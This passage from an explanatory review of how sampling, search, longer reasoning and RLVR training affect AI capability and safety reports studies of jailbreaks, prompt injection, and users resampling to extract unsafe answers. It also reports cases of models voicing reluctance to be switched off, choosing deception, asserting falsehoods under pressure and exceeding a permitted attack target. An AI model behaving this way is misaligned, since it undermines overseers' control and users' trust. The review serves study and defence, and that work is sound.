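| Limit on average harm | λ | Average harm with best-of-20 |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −4.00 | 0.6 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.7 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No value works | – |

Lowering the average from −4.25 to −4.50 took a penalty ten times as large, at which point the ranking almost ignores helpfulness. No penalty could lower the average to −5, because the selected responses can be no safer than the safest ones the model generated.

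On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-20 with a λ of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety of any method that left the model unchanged. It was about as safe as SafeDPO, a training method, and more helpful. Safe RLHF, which trains the model on separate helpfulness and harm scores, did best overall.

These results came from specialised scoring models. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same responses, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-20. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. A judge that barely distinguishes the two qualities would miss a trade-off between them. But the penalty may also have raised the specialised scores more than it improved the responses, and settling this would take human ratings.

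Both judges ranked Safe RLHF, a training method, first. Best-of-20 was far quicker to set up and lets a developer change the limit without retraining, but it must generate twenty samples for every answer.

### Steering each step towards safety

Token-by-token search can avoid a harmful answer before the model finishes writing it. *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this against a jailbreak attack that usually succeeds on Llama 3 8B. The table shows how often the attack still worked on two sets of harmful prompts when each defence had the same amount of computation.

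| Defence | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

The standard search methods did worse than best-of-n because they needed more computation. At each step they ran a safety model on every candidate next token, whereas best-of-n ran it once per complete response. Qiu and colleagues retrained the safety model to score all possible next tokens in a single run, and used it in a form of beam search. Their method needed roughly 60 trillion arithmetic operations to reduce the attack's success rate to about 40%, compared with 190 trillion for the best alternative.

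Widening the search made the attack succeed less often, but with diminishing returns. The attack worked on 82.7% of prompts when the search kept one partial response at a time, 49.7% when it kept 16, and 33.6% when it kept 64. Responses were at most 32 tokens long, about two sentences, so the test could not show whether longer answers would have become harmful later on.

In selected examples, Saffron-1's search preserved more variety in responses than DeepAlign, a training method designed for the same attack. About 77% of DeepAlign's responses began with the same refusal, while Saffron-1 sometimes pointed a user in distress towards help. Training with more varied examples might avoid this repetition, so it is not necessarily a drawback of training in general.

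### Changing how the model reads a prompt

*Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a method that changes the model's input instead of choosing among its outputs. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The method makes small random changes to a prompt's embeddings, generates a response to each version and scores the responses for harm with OpenAI's moderation service. It then shifts the embeddings in the direction that seems to reduce harm. It repeats these steps until the harm score falls below 0.1 or it has completed ten rounds. The changes are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

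In a test on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts, the procedure left no prompts that led to flagged responses for four of five models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the number of such prompts fell from 218 to 0, while three earlier defences left between 85 and 199. For the smallest model, the one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, it fell from 278 to 59. The procedure took about 8 to 29 seconds on average for prompts that needed it, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

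The zero counts of flagged responses are less impressive than they look, because the same moderation service guided the search and judged the result. The search continues until the service gives a low score, so almost any method that reaches one will have no flagged responses. The baselines did not include plain resampling against the same service, which would be a useful comparison. An independent judge could find harm that the service misses.

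The method did not raise harm scores on 210 harmless prompts with suspicious wording. This suggests that it doesn't make safe answers more harmful, but harm scores don't measure whether the answers remained useful. Saglam and Kalogerias say that their method amplifies a model's existing safety training and does not fully replace it, which fits the weaker result for Gemma.

### Small failure rates at large scale

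A failure rate that looks negligible in testing can still mean a lot of harm. If an assistant gives 10 million answers a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, that is 100 harmful answers a day. Making failures ten times rarer would still leave 10 a day, or more than 3,600 a year.

Tests of ordinary size cannot rule out rates like these. After 2,000 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.15%, or 1,500 failures in a million similar prompts. The risk is worse if the test measures only average harm, which is what Chittepu and colleagues' method limits. They acknowledge that controlling the average can miss rare but severe failures.

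Users can also resample, by asking again in the hope that one attempt gets past the safeguards. If each attempt has probability r of producing an unsafe answer, the coverage formula gives the chance of at least one unsafe answer in k independent attempts as 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, which rises with k.

An average failure rate can hide how much retrying helps a user get an unsafe answer. Suppose 0.01% of all answers are unsafe. If every request carries the same risk, a user who tries twenty times has only a 0.2% chance of getting an unsafe answer. But if the failures all come from one request in a thousand, each attempt at such a request has a 10% chance of producing an unsafe answer, and twenty attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one. A user looking for harmful answers will concentrate on requests like these.

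Resampling by the developer can even help such a user. Suppose the model gives an unsafe answer to a certain request 30% of the time, and the filter accepts every safe answer and 5% of unsafe ones. If the system refuses whenever the filter rejects the first answer, 1.5% of attempts produce an unsafe answer. If it resamples until an answer passes, the rate rises to 2.1%, because each rejection leads to another sample, which may be unsafe and still pass. The user then needs 33 attempts instead of 46 for an even chance of getting an unsafe answer.

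Refusing is often better than resampling when a request is dangerous. A refusal is a good response to someone who asks how to make a poison, whereas an arithmetic question needs a correct answer, which the developer has to find. Refusing does hurt people whose harmless requests the filter misjudges, because they would have received a useful answer if the system had tried again.

A provider can also respond to repeated attempts instead of judging each answer separately. Saglam and Kalogerias note that services use moderation scores to flag accounts as well as to block responses. Limiting retries after several flagged responses would reduce k in the formula, though it wouldn't help against a user who succeeds on the first attempt or spreads attempts over several accounts.

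All of these protections work only if the provider runs them. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can generate text without the filter, the ranking or the search. Qiu and colleagues say that safety through search works only for closed models. If the weights are public, the only safeguards that come with every copy are those trained into the model, and further training can weaken them.

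## Longer reasoning

Each step in a chain of thought can draw on the earlier ones, whereas repeated samples are independent. A model writing its fiftieth step can read the first 49, so it can apply a rule it recalled earlier, notice an earlier mistake or build on it. Longer reasoning can therefore lead a model to often give an answer it would almost never give otherwise, as happens with some stored facts. But the same trained weights produce every step, and they also determine how the model checks and revises its work.

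### Revising an answer step by step

Suppose the model has a provisional answer at every point in its reasoning. Let g be the chance that a step turns a bad answer into a good one, and h the chance that it turns a good answer into a bad one. If these chances stay constant, the probability of a good answer approaches

g / (g + h)

as the reasoning gets longer, whatever the first answer was. After k steps, the distance from that limit is (1 − g − h)ᵏ times what it was at the start.

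In the student's speed calculation, 70% of first answers are right. If each further step corrects 10% of wrong answers and makes 1% of right ones wrong, accuracy is 89% after 20 steps and approaches 91%. Her essay also gets a candid assessment 70% of the time at first. But each further step might turn 5% of candid assessments into flattery, perhaps because the model predicts that criticism would upset her, and only 1% of flattering ones into candid ones. Candour would then fall to 32% after 20 steps and approach 17%.

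Average accuracy can rise and then fall because g and h differ between prompts. For example, if half the problems in a benchmark start at 20% accuracy, with g = 20% and h = 5%, and the other half start at 95%, with g and h both 1%, average accuracy rises from 58% to 82% after ten steps, then falls to 68% after a hundred. In real reasoning, g and h also change with what the model has already written.

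### More reasoning against attacks

Some of the clearest gains are in robustness, a model's ability to keep to its instructions when someone is trying to make it break them. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They had the models reason for longer, with no extra training against the attacks.

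In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. For any fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the attack's success rate fell towards zero as the reasoning grew. In one example, the model considered answering 42, then recognised that this request came from the passage it had been told to ignore, and did the multiplication correctly. More reasoning also reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in web pages to zero in most settings.

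Forty people then tried to get o1-preview to break its content policies, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They found 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels. The researchers also tested each level with the 80 prompts that had worked at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
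| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The extra reasoning roughly doubled the average number of attempts needed for a successful attack, but it did not stop a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would succeed at least once about 99% of the time at the lowest reasoning level and 90% at the highest.

The paper reports several exceptions. In one, the attacker wanted the model to give seven times the right answer, and more reasoning first made the attack more successful, then less. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model could not work out what the attacker was asking for, so a little more reasoning helped it comply.

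More reasoning also gave little protection when the policy was ambiguous. An automated attacker that could rephrase harmful requests usually succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Some of the answers it obtained may not have broken any policy, because the rephrased question often had a legitimate purpose. More reasoning did steadily improve the models' scores on a fixed set of known jailbreaks.

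At every requested level of reasoning except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases with reasoning of median length. In the longest cases, the model seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops. Attackers can exploit this by distracting the model, or they can try to make it reason too little.

Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for a model to follow a safety policy under attack: the model can tell instructions from other text, a suitable policy exists, the model knows that policy, and it can apply the policy to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments show that more reasoning helps with the last condition, but not that it can supply the other three.

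### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested the same idea on 12 open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut off reasoning at a set budget and inserted "Wait" if a model began to finish early. The table gives approximate results for individual models; higher percentages mean safer behaviour.

| Behaviour measured | Model | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
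|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer ignores a planted instruction | QwQ-32B | 35% | 75% |
| Final answer keeps a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | 60% | 80% |
| Final answer refuses a harmful request | Qwen3-8B | 70% | 70% |
| Reasoning text shows no sign of the planted instruction | R1-Qwen-14B | 90% | under 20% |

The gains came where the prompt stated the rule explicitly, for example by telling the model not to follow any instructions found in the data. There was no clear change on harmful requests, which leave more to judgement.

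The last row measures the reasoning text instead of the final answer, and there the effect reverses. This is partly because of how Wu and colleagues count failures, since a longer text has more places for something unsafe to appear. If each token has a one-in-10,000 chance of being unsafe, the coverage formula gives a 1% chance that a 100-token text contains at least one unsafe token, and an 80% chance for a 16,000-token text. A model whose reasoning repeats a secret along with a reminder not to reveal it would fail this test even if its final answer was safe.

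Whether this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A planted instruction usually has to change the final answer to do any harm, but secrets and directions for doing something dangerous have leaked as soon as an attacker can read them in the reasoning.

Hiding the reasoning text is only a partial remedy, because some agents act while they reason. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models call tools while reasoning. As the reasoning budget grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which one of Microsoft's Phi-4 models made an unsafe call rose from 0% to about 13%. The models had no built-in ability to call tools, so the exact figure is weak evidence about commercial agents.

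### Robustness before reasoning

Longer reasoning did much less against images that attackers had altered to mislead the model. In Zaremba and colleagues' test on one set of such images, the attack success rate fell from 46% at the start to 39% at the highest reasoning level shown.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation called the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra computation helps more when the model's training data resemble the components of the attacked input. A model that misreads an altered image will reason from the misreading, however carefully it proceeds. Training on altered images gives the model an accurate reading to reason from.

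They used 200 images to compare three related vision models that had received different amounts of training against such attacks. Each model had to pick the right label for each image from 30 options.

| Training against attacks | Ordinary images, without → with reasoning | Altered images, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
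| Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

Reasoning helped the two trained models as much on altered images as on ordinary ones, but it helped the untrained model only about half as much on altered images. The largest and smallest gains on altered images differ by only nine images out of 200, so this table alone is weak evidence. Two much larger models without this training also gained little on altered images (0.5 and 5 points), which suggests that size does not substitute for the training.

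In a further experiment, researchers changed only the image-processing component of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model, training it to resist attacks. Thousands of tokens of reasoning produced significant gains on altered images only after this training. For one picture of a weevil, the retrained model's output mentioned the characteristic snout 28 times and identified the insect correctly, while the original model's output described the snout as absent.

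Most of this evidence concerns images and fairly small models, so it may not carry over to text. If it does, longer reasoning will probably build on safety training more than replace it.

### Tasks that get worse with reasoning

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. In one set-up, they asked the model for different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let it choose how much to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length.

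The first task was simply to count the fruits someone had, an apple and an orange, but the prompt also contained irrelevant statistics or computer code. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but with longer reasoning its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the distraction was mathematical and to about 80% when it was code. With five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

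These distractions affected OpenAI's o3 less, but it made a different mistake. When a trivial question resembled a famous puzzle such as the birthday paradox, it tried to apply the puzzle's complicated solution. Adding distractions improved its accuracy, probably because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were much less useful. Including a few students with their actual grades in the prompt largely corrected this.

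The results for logic puzzles depended on the set-up. When models chose their own reasoning length, the longest answers were less accurate and full of second-guessing. When Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget, the pattern was much less consistent. They also found no decline on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that longer reasoning can make answers worse, but not that it usually does.

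They then gave the models 15 sets of questions about safety-related attitudes. On questions about being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 expressed willingness in 60% of its answers, falling to 47% as it reasoned for longer. It tended to say it had no sense of self-preservation when it answered without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget it often described a reluctance to stop existing, while questioning whether that reluctance was real or simulated. On the same questions, o3's willingness rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's hardly changed.

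Gema and colleagues call such effects "model- and task-specific rather than a universal phenomenon". They chose to examine these questions because the trend was clear, while most of the other safety trends were flat or noisy, and this selection makes a chance result more likely. The questions also measure what a model says about being switched off, and a model could express reluctance without ever resisting. Even so, a developer who had tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with short reasoning would have missed the change.

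### How often right answers turn wrong

Longer answers can be less accurate because models write more on hard problems, so a decline in accuracy with length does not by itself show that the extra reasoning causes errors. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems, using 500 tokens each, and 40% of hard ones, using 5,000 each. Its long answers are less accurate than its short ones, but cutting them short could make it fail even more of the hard problems.

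This problem affects *Know When to Stop* (2026), which found that accuracy fell steadily as reasoning got longer in 960 attempts by Nemotron-4B at 30 competition problems. Explicit changes of strategy, such as "let me try another way", were more than four times as common in wrong attempts as in right ones. They are a useful warning sign, but a model may change strategy because its first one has already failed.

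Experimentally setting the reasoning length gives better evidence about cause. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 model on 60 AIME problems. Accuracy rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then slipped to 54.9% with 16,000. The large gain is more convincing than the final drop, which is much too small to rely on, especially as these percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of problems. On an easier set of problems, the best budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest.

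In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning after every step and made it answer immediately. This let them count the problems on which the model gave the right answer partway through an attempt but finished with a wrong one.

| Model and benchmark | Right without reasoning | Right after full reasoning | Right at some point | Right at some point, wrong at the end |
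|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% |

Reasoning raised accuracy in all four cases, even though the models lost many right answers in the process. The AIME percentages match whole numbers of 12 and 18 problems, so they are much less certain than the GPQA ones.

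The last column also overstates the harm. Like coverage, it counts any right answer, including a lucky guess that there was no reason to keep. Five random guesses at a four-option GPQA question would include the right answer 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues point out that losses on image problems were more common with open-ended questions (24%) than with multiple choice (11%), the opposite of what guessing alone would predict. But the open-ended questions may have been harder.

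Arithmetic errors caused few of the losses. A model used to judge 4,842 cases from the image benchmarks attributed most of them to faulty logic or a misreading of the picture. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase.

Researchers disagree about why long reasoning goes wrong. One explanation, described in *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), is that errors build up from step to step, at a rate that depends on how hard each step is. Breaking a problem into smaller steps makes each one easier but gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Ten steps with a 1% error rate all succeed 90% of the time, while a hundred steps with a 0.5% error rate all succeed only 61% of the time. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead argues that the limit comes from attention, the mechanism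 a model uses to draw on earlier text.

Stopping sooner does not solve the problem by itself. When Caldarella and colleagues ended the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for five steps, they cut its length by about half, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. An answer can stay the same because it is right or because the model is stuck. Finding the best stopping point would require a way to recognise the right answer, which is the same problem as selecting among samples.

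### Reasoning and honesty

Reasoning may make models more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and that person would lose a raise by correcting the mistake. Models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families either chose at once or first reasoned for up to 64 sentences. They favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they chose at once, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. Gemini 3 Flash, a model trained to reason, was also more honest after reasoning.

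The reasoning text only partly supports the obvious explanation, that reasoning turns up good arguments for honesty. Another model read Gemma's reasoning with the decision removed and tried to predict the choice. It was right for 97% of the honest choices but only 53% of the deceptive ones, close to chance. Many of the texts simply listed advantages and disadvantages of both options.

Yuan and colleagues argue instead that deceptive answers are less stable. Rewording the dilemma, drawing a new sample or adding noise to the model's internal calculations reversed deceptive choices much more often than honest ones. In the terms used earlier, g is larger than h, so a long enough chain of thought tends to end in honesty.

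Some of this difference is expected simply because honest choices are more common. If every sample had an independent 80% chance of being honest, a new sample would reverse 80% of deceptive choices and only 20% of honest ones. A better test used only attempts in which reasoning had changed the choice, with equal numbers of changes in each direction. The model still stayed honest for longer stretches than it stayed deceptive.

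*Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) fits this account. Models generally used more reasoning tokens when told to answer untruthfully, as they might if honesty were their default. Another possible explanation is that inventing a false answer takes more work.

These dilemmas test what a model recommends to someone else, and a model could recommend honesty while deceiving its own users. If this explanation is right and reasoning moves a model towards its most stable answer, reasoning will also make flattery more common in a model whose training made flattery the stable answer. Yuan and colleagues found that reasoning made different models honest on largely different dilemmas, which suggests that stability depends more on each model's training than on the dilemma.

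### Effort settings in 2026 models

Developers now usually let users choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, has five effort levels from low to max. More effort still brings large gains on some hard tasks, but not for every model. On FrontierCode Diamond, a difficult programming benchmark, Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at max, according to Digital Applied (2026), while the older GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every level.

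On easier tasks there may be nothing left to gain from longer reasoning. Natural 20, a newsletter, reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the problems of the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort, with no sign of a decline from overthinking. But the highest setting is not always the best. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 notes that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than max.

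Recent results on honesty and rule-following mostly concern training. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also says new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra significantly harder to jailbreak.

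These figures show that behaviour varies greatly between models that can all reason at length, but because they compare different models, they cannot show how more reasoning effort affects any one of them. They also do not establish whether current Claude models show a drop in willingness to be switched off similar to Claude Sonnet 4's. The zero for GPT-6 Astra is limited evidence too, because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

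### Which faults more reasoning corrects

Reasoning is most likely to correct a fault when the model has the right standard but fails to apply it, as with the arithmetic slip or an answer that follows a planted instruction despite a clear rule against it. If the standard is wrong, more reasoning can make the fault worse. A model whose goal is to please the student may use the extra steps to find more convincing praise, and an agent willing to cheat may find a cheat that is harder to detect.

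Developers can tell these apart most directly by measuring the fault at several effort levels with the same prompts. The levels should cover the whole range that users can choose, because more reasoning can worsen the fault in one part of the range and reduce it in another. In the attack that aimed for seven times the right answer, a developer who compared only the two lowest levels would have concluded that reasoning made the model less safe.

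It also helps to make the model answer partway through its reasoning, then to count how often bad answers turn good by the end and how often good ones turn bad. If more answers improve than worsen, a larger reasoning budget should help. If more worsen, the developer should shorten the reasoning, change the prompt or retrain the model. Reading the reasoning is a poor substitute for these counts because it predicted deceptive choices badly.

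Another test is to give the model information it might lack. Examples of real grades corrected the model's grade predictions, which suggests that the errors came from missing information. If a model can state a rule and correctly judge other people's violations of it, but still breaks the rule after long reasoning, more reasoning is unlikely to fix the problem.

Testing whether longer reasoning reduces a fault takes many more answers when the fault is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the fault rate from 60% to 47%, a developer needs about 230 independent answers at each effort level. For a drop from 1% to 0.5%, the developer needs about 4,700 at each level.

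## What training changes that sampling does not

Training can make a good answer more likely on the first attempt, which saves the computation needed to search for one. It is harder to tell whether training also produces good answers that the original model would practically never give. If it does, retraining can repair faults that search cannot. Reasoning problems are convenient for testing this, because researchers can check the answers automatically and draw hundreds of samples from a model before and after training.

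### How RLVR works

RLVR begins with ordinary sampling. The model writes a group of answers to each training problem, often eight, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. In a widely used version called GRPO, the software then computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

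Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of eight sampled answers is right, its advantage is 2.6 and that of each wrong answer is −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, calculates how often this happens when right answers are rare.

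| Chance that one answer is right | Groups of eight with no right answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 0.2% | 98.4% |

With unlimited samples, rare right answers would be safe. In an idealised form of the training, which maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, a success rate of p becomes

p × eᵝ / (p × eᵝ + 1 − p),

where β sets how strongly the training pushes. This multiplies the odds of a right answer by the same factor on every problem, so p never falls. With a factor of 100, a success rate of 1% becomes 50%.

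Zhou argues that real training departs from this ideal because hard problems provide almost no training signal, while updates from easier problems change the same weights. These updates make the model more likely to use its usual approach, so a right answer that used to appear once in 200 samples can stop appearing before training has rewarded it.

### Ahead at one attempt, behind at hundreds

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared RLVR-trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points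 at 128 attempts.

A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but reduces it to zero on the second. The average success rate of one attempt rises from 5% to 45%. From 14 attempts onwards, however, the base model has higher coverage, and at 100 attempts its coverage is 99%, compared with 50% for the trained model.

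On the 2024 AIME, the base models solved nearly every problem that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that training had made existing reasoning more likely without adding any. Making the trained model's sampling as random as the base model's did not restore the lost coverage. They also tried six training algorithms. In every case, the trained model's success rate on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's coverage at 256 attempts, so each algorithm captured only part of what a perfect choice among the base model's samples would have given.

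These curves cannot prove that an answer is absent from the base model, because no run of failed samples can rule it out. They also cannot prove that training can never add a new answer. If training raised an answer's probability from one in 100,000 to one in ten, the answer would be new for all practical purposes.

### Questions gained and lost

Total coverage can hide changes in the set of questions a model solves. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) therefore compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash?*, with budgets of about 1,000 to 16,384 samples per question in their main tests. The table gives four of their comparisons.

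| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a question that a model solves about once per budget may be counted as solved or unsolved. But chance alone should produce roughly as many gains as losses, and 175 against 48 is much too lopsided for that. The difference for the Phi-4 model could easily be chance.

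Most of the benefit came on questions that both versions could solve. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time with one attempt, compared with 12% for its base model, and both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the base model, but with 1,024 attempts it scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

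Not all training causes this loss. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways, once by reinforcement learning and once by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Reinforcement learning caused a net loss on four of six benchmarks, and fine-tuning caused none. On Minerva, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%).

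### Were the base models guessing?

A base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and coverage counts this as a success. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such answers explain the crossing curves. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K samples has both a right answer and correct reasoning. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR beat its base model at every K up to 1,024.

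They also explain why rewarding only right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, faulty reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of the samples reason correctly. In a large group, samples with correct reasoning have an average advantage of about 1.0 and the rest about −0.43, so training favours correct reasoning. The proof requires a group with both right and wrong answers, so it doesn't apply to the groups where every answer fails, which Zhou blames for lost coverage.

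An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning, and its errors matter more as the number of samples, K, grows. Suppose a base model reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning in 5% of samples, and the judge wrongly approves 5% of those. With 1,024 samples, the base model would get credit for the problem 92% of the time. This error would favour whichever model guesses more, probably the base model, so it can't explain the trained model's lead. The judge could instead have produced that lead by rejecting sound but sketchy reasoning, if base models write more sketchily. Wen and colleagues report that manual checks supported the judge.

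Yue and colleagues had already checked whether guessing explained their results. They read the reasoning for the hardest GSM8K problems that each model solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also found crossing curves in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. Guessing therefore probably inflates base models' scores on some mathematics benchmarks but does not explain the whole effect.

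### Finishing, reliability and reach

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, October 2026) divides the gain on a single attempt into three parts. Finishing is the gain from answering before the token limit. Reliability is the gain from being right more often when the model does finish. Reach is the gain on problems that the original model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the same quantity with the original and trained models swapped.

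Yang compared 20 released models of up to 32 billion parameters with the reasoning models they were trained from. At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Giving the original models more tokens often helped as much as the training did. On problems where the trained models did better at 4,000 tokens, they scored 68%, while the original models scored 44% at that limit and 80% with 64,000 tokens. Where the original models already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain from training came from greater reliability.

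Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Even this may overstate new ability, because a model that fails eight times could still have a 31% chance of success per attempt. Yang drew more samples or read the solutions for 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only 3.5% of them still seemed beyond the original model.

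Factual recall seems to follow the same pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave models a large lead on factual questions with up to 64 samples, but the lead narrowed as the number of samples approached 256. The training appears to have made stored facts easier to recall without adding many new ones.

### Where training does extend the range

Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, can supply what a model's own samples lack. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled model had higher coverage than its base model at every k they tested.

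Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) combined a little distillation with RLVR in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They first drew 256 samples per problem to find problems that a model solved rarely or never. They then trained the model on a teacher's solutions to ten problems of each kind and applied RLVR to problems of suitable difficulty. After three such rounds, coverage at 256 samples was on average 9.8 points above the base models' across five models, whereas ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

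These results show that a training procedure can extend the range of problems a model can solve in practice, but not that RLVR did so alone, because the teacher's solutions gave the model correct answers to learn from where all of its own attempts had failed. Also, two of the three benchmarks were 30-question AIME exams, where a single question changes the score by 3.3 points.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning alone can make very rare answers more likely. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on chess, where they could check every move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes made nearly absent correct moves more likely, but it also reinforced wrong moves, and coverage at 16 attempts stayed almost flat for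 the larger models. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on a model partway through pretraining raised both its one-attempt score and its coverage at 32 attempts.

A result from a larger model is harder to interpret. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. On the project's own test problems, coverage at four attempts rose from 14.3% to 84.3%. The training combined imitation of worked examples with reinforcement learning, and the combination did better than imitation alone. But four attempts are too few to tell whether the starting model would catch up if given hundreds. The specifications also use a format designed for the project, so part of the gain may come from learning that format.

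The biggest published study of training at scale doesn't settle the matter. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time, including one run of 100,000 hours. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives the curve that the study fitted:

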